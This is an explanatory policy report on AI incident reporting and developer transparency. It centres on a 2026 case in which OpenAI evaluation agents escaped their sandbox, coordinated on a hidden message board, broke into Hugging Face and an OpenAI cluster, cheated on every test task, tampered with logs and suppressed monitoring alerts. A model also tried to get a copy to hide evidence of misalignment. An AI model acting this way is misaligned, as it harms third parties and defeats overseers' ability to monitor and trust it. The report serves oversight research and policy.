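The cheating is also evidence about alignment, and METR found it partly reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly overtly, and OpenAI had detected incidents through its own monitoring and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, and gave some of the credit to the company's practice of not training against the chain of thought. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the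 model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

Less than three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which drew fewer flags but also revealed less in its chain of thought. These results are consistent with Astra being better aligned, but also with it being better at hiding misbehaviour. METR doubts that ordinary pre-release tests can tell the two apart, and thinks that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

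## Reporting of internal use and incidents

Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model used only internally may never get one. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release it and first described it publicly after it had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

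### Models that help to build other models

Release reports come late even for models that reach the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development. By the time outsiders read about such a model, it may already have written code, run experiments or produced training data for the next one.

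If a model used internally is misaligned, the harm may outlast the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could manipulate safety research, leave exploitable weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data. For example, if a company has an unreleased model write the graders for its next model, and the unreleased model tends to overlook faked test results, the next model will earn rewards for faking them. The next model's system card would list the tests it passed but probably not the model that wrote the graders, so a reader who noticed the faking could not trace it to its source or guess which other models share the fault.

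Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This makes sense because a model may have much more access, and fewer safeguards, when the company uses it than when customers do. But the definition doesn't clearly cover models that are being evaluated, so a company could follow the proposal faithfully and leave them out. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they attacked Hugging Face.

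### Four kinds of information about internal use

California and the European Union require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies what the reports should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose that the reports cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Under capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, where they are much more capable, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computation they use. Outsiders could then see whether unreleased models were far more capable than the ones they can test. They could also infer something about an internal model's alignment training from knowing that it was a variant of a public one. The main danger is that a company may speed up its own automated research when it learns that a rival has shifted computation to such research. Charnock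 and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving regulators the details. This may not help much, since a rival reacts to the trend rather than the exact figures. Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, which is probably enough to worry a competitor.

Reports on internal use cover the tasks that models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This information indicates how much damage a misaligned model could do. If models made 10,000 changes a month, 500 would go unreviewed even if people checked 95 per cent of them. A misaligned model that could predict which changes people would skip might need only one of them to do damage. Reporting this information may reveal developers' valuable methods to competitors, or attract a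 regulator's attention by showing how little developers supervise their models. Confidential reporting solves the first problem but not the second.

Developers would also describe their safety mitigations, including how they monitor internal models, how they have tried to defeat their own monitors, and how the models score on alignment tests. Outside experts can find weaknesses that the company has missed. A METR employee, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitor could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues respond by separating alignment practices, which shape how a model tends to behave, from safeguards, which catch it when it misbehaves. Developers can publish their alignment practices fairly safely and show the details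 of their safeguards only to trusted parties. This division suits broad alignment, because rivals most need to learn the alignment practices.

Governance covers which uses the company prohibits, who has access to internal models, how employees report problems, and what the company does when a model behaves worryingly. Anthropic disclosed that it stress-tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using the model widely inside the company, so readers can judge whether that was long enough. However, a company with weak procedures might avoid examining them closely so that it has nothing embarrassing to report. A company with mediocre procedures could also point to a rival's worse ones to justify not improving.

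Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports on internal use to extra sections in system cards. A developer would publish a report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The Hugging Face case suggests that 90 days is too long. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May 2026, and a report 90 days later, on 10 August, would have come four weeks after the attack. An earlier report would have required someone with authority at OpenAI to recognise that something significant had changed.

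### From detection to shared lessons

Incident reports are supposed to catch what scheduled reports miss. Before an incident at one company can improve another company's models, somebody has to detect it, and the company has to decide whether it meets the legal definition. If it does, the company has to report it to the right agency before a deadline. Then somebody has to investigate the cause, and the findings have to reach other developers. The American state laws are most specific about the deadline and the recipient. They leave much of the detection and classification to the company, and they do not guarantee an independent investigation or a public account of the lessons.

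In the Hugging Face case, detection worked better than classification. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report, both published on 26 August, describe a series of warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board, on which supposedly isolated agents exchanged notes.
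- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the affected system. OpenAI took it offline, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

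The leaders of incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test.

If a law had required OpenAI to report what its responders found on 27 June, New York's 72-hour deadline (not then in force) would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the attack. A confidential report would not have stopped the agents by itself, but someone senior would probably have had to approve its description of the agents' actions and might then have stopped the evaluation.

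### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face to have some compromised credentials revoked. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so discovered its role in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

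| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, to the public | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI, to Hugging Face | OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI, to the public | Its responsibility, with preliminary findings |
| 28 July | OpenAI, to the public | The main model was never meant for release; agents had also used accounts on four other services |
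| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on a message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI, to the public | The earlier warnings and the gaps in monitoring |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, to the public | An outside analysis of the agents' behaviour |

The early accounts were incomplete in important ways. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release", which it corrected a week later. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, without mentioning that staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June. The company may not yet have worked this out. If the law had required a single report within 72 hours or 15 days, the company would probably have filed one without the most useful information. Developers need to file a quick notice and then a fuller report when they know more.

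The most important addition in August was about monitoring. OpenAI had been monitoring the chains of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations from which the attack came. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a June summary of its safeguards, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it monitored most internal use, and readers would not have known that these evaluations were excluded. Companies should therefore state in their reports on internal use which activities they do not monitor.

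OpenAI's technical report and the accompanying summary also contain lessons for other developers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers can respond by training models to stop when a task appears impossible. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These precautions seem easy enough to adopt that rivals might copy them. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report with California, its rivals would not have learned any of this.

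METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds evidence about how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board, and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI explains that most of this effort was pointless because the agents wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained their answers.

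These findings make the agents look worse than the first accounts did. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an agent can avoid unnecessary damage to its victim while trying to deceive the people who grade it. The attempted deception is more worrying for alignment.

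However, OpenAI limited the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The version of their report on Redwood Research's website gives a longer period that starts on 26 June. Both periods leave out what OpenAI's staff saw in May and the days from 13 to 19 July, when the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The investigators also studied the agents' behaviour rather than the company's decision to resume the evaluations. They did state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

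A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested making it compulsory for incidents above a certain severity. METR also wants investigations to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

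### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's government said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions support this conclusion. Nobody has reported harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic. The agents were out of control for days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and no one is known to have been hurt.

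The case for reporting was strongest under the provision on models that deceive their developers, since the agents tried to tamper with logs. The provision exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so it is arguable whether the exemption applied. It would be harder to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, because this requires a judgement about what the same behaviour could lead to elsewhere.

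The reporting threshold depends largely on what happens to the victim. If the same agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it. The fault in the models would have been the same in both cases, and an investigator would have wanted to know about it equally in either.

The threshold also affects how long victims wait to hear about an intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI warned the company nine days after the first breach on 11 July, by which time Hugging Face already knew. The delay appears to have been much longer in Australia. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The intrusion reportedly involved a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reportedly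 told the Australian government in September. If those dates are right, the delay was between 63 and 121 days.

Even 63 days is more than four times California's 15-day limit. But that limit runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI may not have discovered this one until it reviewed its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. If it found the intrusion in September, it could have met a 15-day deadline even though the victim waited for months. Better monitoring reduces the delay before discovery, which shorter reporting deadlines don't affect.

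### The aftermath in California

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to do more to stop models from circumventing the developer's internal security.

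OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the intrusion in Australia. But it would not cover the incident in which the agents seized administrator access to OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved. This omission is serious if a misaligned model can tamper with the systems that train its successors.

Governor Newsom's order in September went further by directing two state agencies to recommend ways of extending incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for recommendations on outside evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks, and a way to shut models down in an emergency, which was part of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The recommendations were due on 16 November and could be the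 basis for a special legislative session.

Meanwhile, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of September he announced that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and on 16 November he sued the company.

The lawsuit makes two claims, neither of which depends on SB 53's reporting threshold. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, under section 3494 of the Civil Code, is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI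 misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. A spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

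The state wants an injunction, restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count the violations very differently, but an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. The claim about misleading statements could also matter to other developers. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to mislead people in their reports, partly because regulators can later use the written record as evidence against them. That argument would be stronger if the state won.

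### How much should developers have to report?

The best argument for a broad definition of an incident is that the incidents that warn of serious failures are often minor. What OpenAI observed in late May caused no reported harm, but those observations were much more useful than a report after the attack would have been. Under a narrow definition, the state mostly hears about failures after they have harmed people.

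However, a broad definition could bury an agency in trivial reports. Suppose developers have 2,000 minor incidents a year, of which 20 are warnings of something serious, and an agency can investigate 200. If it chooses at random, it will find only two of the 20. If it sorts the reports well enough that a serious warning is five times as likely to be investigated as a trivial one, it will find nine or ten. To find that many at random, it would need nearly five times the capacity. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

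The number of reports would depend on what counts as an incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", though IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If five developers each reported 80 a year, the state would receive about eight reports a week, which a small office could handle. If developers had to report every attempt to cheat on a test, the office might receive thousands. Developers could instead promptly report any case where a model escaped its test environment or gained unauthorised access to any system, including the developer's own, and submit only regular totals of lesser misbehaviour.

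A more difficult objection is that companies may stop looking for incidents if they have to report what they find. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on monitoring, finds ten incidents, and saves $1 million by fixing each one early. It gains $8 million overall. But if each report also costs it $1 million in legal costs and bad publicity, the company loses $2 million by monitoring.

The California lawsuit could strengthen this incentive. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to investigate and publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, and it would be strange to protect companies from lawsuits over anything they had admitted. A reasonable compromise would be lower penalties for incidents that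 a company reports promptly. In the example, if the cost of each report fell to $300,000, monitoring would bring a gain of $5 million.

OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would also help, because a company could no longer lawfully choose not to look for incidents. The duty matters most for incidents without an outside victim. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told the public, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. If an internal model quietly sabotaged safety research or altered the training of its successor, nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

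## How much developers disclose in practice

Several groups of researchers now regularly measure how much AI developers publish, although they cannot count the incidents that companies keep to themselves. They find that most large developers disclose little about how they build their models and make few commitments that anyone could hold them to. There is little evidence so far that disclosure laws have changed this.

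### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company has published enough about its flagship model. For the 2025 edition, they asked 23 companies to write reports covering all 100. Seven did (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer). The researchers compiled reports on six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), using public information they found with help from an AI agent. They did not score the other ten. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part.

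Two researchers scored every company on every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to their information on about 19 indicators, which raised their totals by nearly 10 points.

The 2025 edition, published that December, seems to be the newest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented it as current in October 2026. The 2025 edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are now well behind the frontier.

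### The 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

IBM does not build frontier models, which makes its result less encouraging. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. The developers whose models used the most computation, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about the data, computation and other resources behind their models. Outsiders can therefore learn most about models that are among the least likely to do serious harm.

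Companies earned 15 per cent of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Copyright lawsuits give them a reason to say little about data. They earned 25 per cent for information on how much people use their models and for what, 26 per cent for computation and 29 per cent for the models' impact. They did much better on documents that customers need anyway. For example, every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model.

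Disclosure about safety was patchy. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. Three showed how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask more questions because they take on a model's risks when they build products on it. This fits the idea that customers can press developers to disclose. However, these customers are asking about risks to themselves, and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

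Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored in the middle of the ranking, from 31 (Meta) to 46 (Anthropic). Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little to gain from reaching the top. They found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not.

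Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Companies can evidently publish a model's parameters without explaining how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

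### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the questions and the selection of companies between the two editions, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. These changes may explain part of the drop, which Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of a Stanford report, presents as a decline in overall disclosure.

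Only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged from 2024, while 36 are modified and 55 are new. Many are also stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

Four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the drop. Five companies from the 2024 edition were absent in 2025, which also affects the comparison.

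In 2024, every scored company wrote its own report and, on average, used it to publish new information for about 17 indicators. Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points.

Some of the decline is probably real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, even though both wrote their own reports in both years. But IBM and Writer scored much higher than before on the stricter questions. A like-for-like comparison could use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies scored in both years. That gives 81 scores a year, too few to draw strong conclusions about the industry.

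### What safety frameworks promise

A company can earn a point in the transparency index by publishing its risk thresholds, whether or not they are sensible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI looked more closely at what companies promise, scoring 12 published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 50 per cent if it covers the criterion moderately well, and 100 per cent if it could hardly be better. A company that says it "may" do something gets a lower score than one that says it will.

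The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues do not expect a young industry to match aviation, so they also calculated that a framework copying the best treatment of each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Every company could read the others' frameworks, yet none had come close to adopting all of the best provisions. This is modest evidence that companies do not automatically learn from what their rivals disclose.

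The most common gaps would matter a great deal if a model were misaligned. No company described a convincing process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than precautions they would take. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits.

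The study covers only what the frameworks contain, so a company with excellent but unpublished practices would get a low score. A company could also get credit for a poor commitment, such as a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible conflict of interest: SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, with its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

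### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than disclosure. Seven independent experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks, governance, and harm the companies' products have already done. The experts base their grades on public documents, benchmark results, news reports, and a survey of the companies, and weigh the indicators as they see fit.

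In the July 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI an F. All nine companies scored higher on sharing information than on "existential safety", which includes their plans and research for controlling and aligning much more capable models. Anthropic, for example, received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. These grades suggest that companies are better at describing what they do than at preparing for the most serious risks, though the graders may have had higher standards for existential safety.

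The table compares the three scorecards. The third column adds up the points for the 14 indicators from the transparency index that seem closest to alignment. These indicators cover risks, the safeguards developers build into a model, and how they want it to behave.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Indicators closest to alignment (out of 14) | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
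|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 13 | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | 6 | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 10 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 6 | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 39 | 8 | 18% | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 10 | 33% | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 5 | None published | F |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 21% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | None published | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | None published | F |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 | – | – |
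| xAI | 14 | 3 | 16% | F |

A dash means the researchers did not score the company. Counting only the indicators closest to alignment moves OpenAI up from seventh place to joint third and Writer down from second to joint sixth. The full index gives an organisation chart the same weight as a risk evaluation. That is reasonable for a measure of general transparency, but it makes the total a poor guide to what a company discloses about alignment.

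### What a high score is worth

For the eight companies that appear in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.84. Much of this correlation may come from both indexes measuring disclosure, so it doesn't establish that transparent companies are safer. The experts who grade safety rely mainly on public information, and they have less to reward when a company publishes little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

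The scores also reflect how much work a company puts into the index. The seven companies that wrote their own transparency reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of this gap is presumably because companies that care about transparency are more willing to write a report, but searching for information is also unreliable. The AI agent found more relevant information than the human researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found more than the agent on 8. Customers and journalists will probably overlook more than these specialists did.

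Effort spent on an index can still be useful if it leads to new disclosures. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models' parameters from theft. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one on protecting parameters, and found that 11 had published nothing on that subject by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to information that companies published for the index.

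Some indicators in the AI Safety Index have little to do with safety practices. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could oppose the prohibition and still have well-aligned models. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but it also received poor grades in areas where answering would have made little difference.

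Companies may not keep the commitments they publish. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left out the thresholds, so readers could not tell from it that Grok 4 had exceeded any of them. Under SB 53, similar conduct could now lead to a fine.

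### Have the laws changed what developers disclose?

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice averaged 45 points in the 2025 transparency index, counting xAI, which signed only part of it. The others averaged 34. The Code almost certainly did not cause this gap, because it appeared when the researchers were already collecting reports and more than a year before the Commission could impose fines. Wan and colleagues also believe that it had not influenced the scores. Companies that already disclosed more may have found it easier to sign.

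The gap also depends heavily on which companies are counted. Without IBM, the signatories average 38 and the gap shrinks to 4 points. Also excluding AI21 Labs, the highest-scoring company that did not sign, widens the gap to 12. Mistral, the only company in the index based in the EU, signed the whole Code and scored 18.

The evidence from 2026 is better. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The content of the changes is more informative than their timing, because a company that revised its framework for reasons unrelated to the law would be less likely to add the topics lawmakers had chosen. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, which the Code treats as a systemic risk, and internal deployment, which SB 53 requires frameworks to address.

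The laws may have had little effect on companies that disclosed nothing before. In June 2026, Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no published safety framework. Mistral may nonetheless be complying with the Code, which lets signatories file their frameworks confidentially, so a scorecard based on public documents cannot capture improvements disclosed only to a regulator.

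More comprehensive frameworks have not always contained stronger promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. The laws could have contributed by making promises enforceable. Competition is at least as plausible an explanation, because some of the companies made their pledges conditional on what rivals do. In December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its existing voluntary policy. If courts treat only the compliance framework as binding, the company's more detailed promises will remain voluntary.

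A stronger test of the laws would be to score the same companies on the same indicators before and after a law took effect, and compare them with companies the law doesn't cover. If the covered companies gained 12 points and the others gained 5, the estimated effect would be 7 points. But the laws cover most of the largest Western developers, and the companies left for comparison are mostly start-ups or Chinese firms that face different pressures.

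The transparency index might also miss much of the effect of the American laws, because they do not require developers to publish the information on training data, computation and usage that developers most often omit. A company could comply fully and gain only a few points. The EU does require a public summary of training content, and Wan and colleagues expect any improvement to be easiest to see there.

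### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

Disclosure laws in other fields are old enough for researchers to look for effects on conduct. One of the best-known examples of disclosure changing how businesses behave comes from Los Angeles County, which began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in their windows in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that restaurants' inspection scores had risen, that customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20 per cent.

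In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital data and came to a different conclusion. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced. Other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same fall in illness, so the end of the outbreak could explain what had looked like an effect of the grades. (Ho is now on the advisory board of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.)

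Researchers who study AI laws could easily make the same mistake. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a few months after the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses and new safeguards that followed it. If developers report fewer serious incidents in 2027, the law may be part of the reason, but so may the events of 2026. Comparing New York with other states would not separate the two causes, because the same models are available in all of them.

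Toxic chemical reporting is in some ways a closer parallel, because factories report on themselves. A 1986 federal law requires American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that companies whose share prices fell most when the figures first came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors could respond because the figures were in pounds of a named chemical, which made it easy to compare a factory's releases with those of its rivals or with its own from the previous year. Investors can't make such a comparison between two AI companies that each describe a risk as "very low".

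In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the factories' reports with readings from the government's air monitors. They found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings, despite how specific the reported numbers were. They could check the reports because the factories did not control the monitors. Outsiders have very few independent readings of how AI models behave inside the companies that build them.

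## Open-weight and open-source developers

When developers let anyone download their models, outsiders can test for themselves how a model behaves, and the developer cannot choose which tests they run. But they can start only after the developer has released the model. A downloaded model also comes with no record of how the developer trained it or which tests it failed during development, unless the developer publishes that too.

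### What each level of release lets outsiders check

Most frontier models are available only through an interface that sends users' text to the developer's computers and returns an answer. Outsiders can test a model this way, but they are testing it together with the developer's filters. The developer can also watch the tests and replace the model between tests.

Anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can keep a fixed copy and test it privately for as long as they like. They can also study its internal workings and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But if the developer ran 50 alignment tests and published only the ten with the best results, outsiders might find some of the unpublished failures by running their own tests, but they would not learn that the developer already knew about them.

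Each further level of release can settle a question that the level before it left open.

| What the developer releases | A question outsiders can settle | A question they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Does the product misbehave in their tests? | Will it be the same model next week? |
| Weights | Does this exact model misbehave, and how easily do its safeguards come off? | Did graders see its reasoning during training? |
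| Weights and code | Did the graders' code give them the reasoning? | Did the training data contain the test questions? |
| Weights, code and data | Did the training data contain the test questions? | Which bad results did the developer leave out? |

Even the last row depends on trust, because the developer could publish a cleaner dataset than the one it used.

Two standards try to define these levels. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the model's architecture, final weights, test results and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data and checkpoints from key stages of training. According to the paper, the lowest class does not give outsiders enough to confirm all of a developer's claims. The framework also requires open licences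 for nearly everything, which rules out many releases. About 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, according to research the paper cites.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a single standard for AI. A developer must release the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, it may describe that data instead. A model trained partly on hospital records could therefore qualify even if the records stayed private. Outsiders could read how the developer filtered the records but could not search them for test questions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the AI standard uses 11 of the Model Openness Framework's components.

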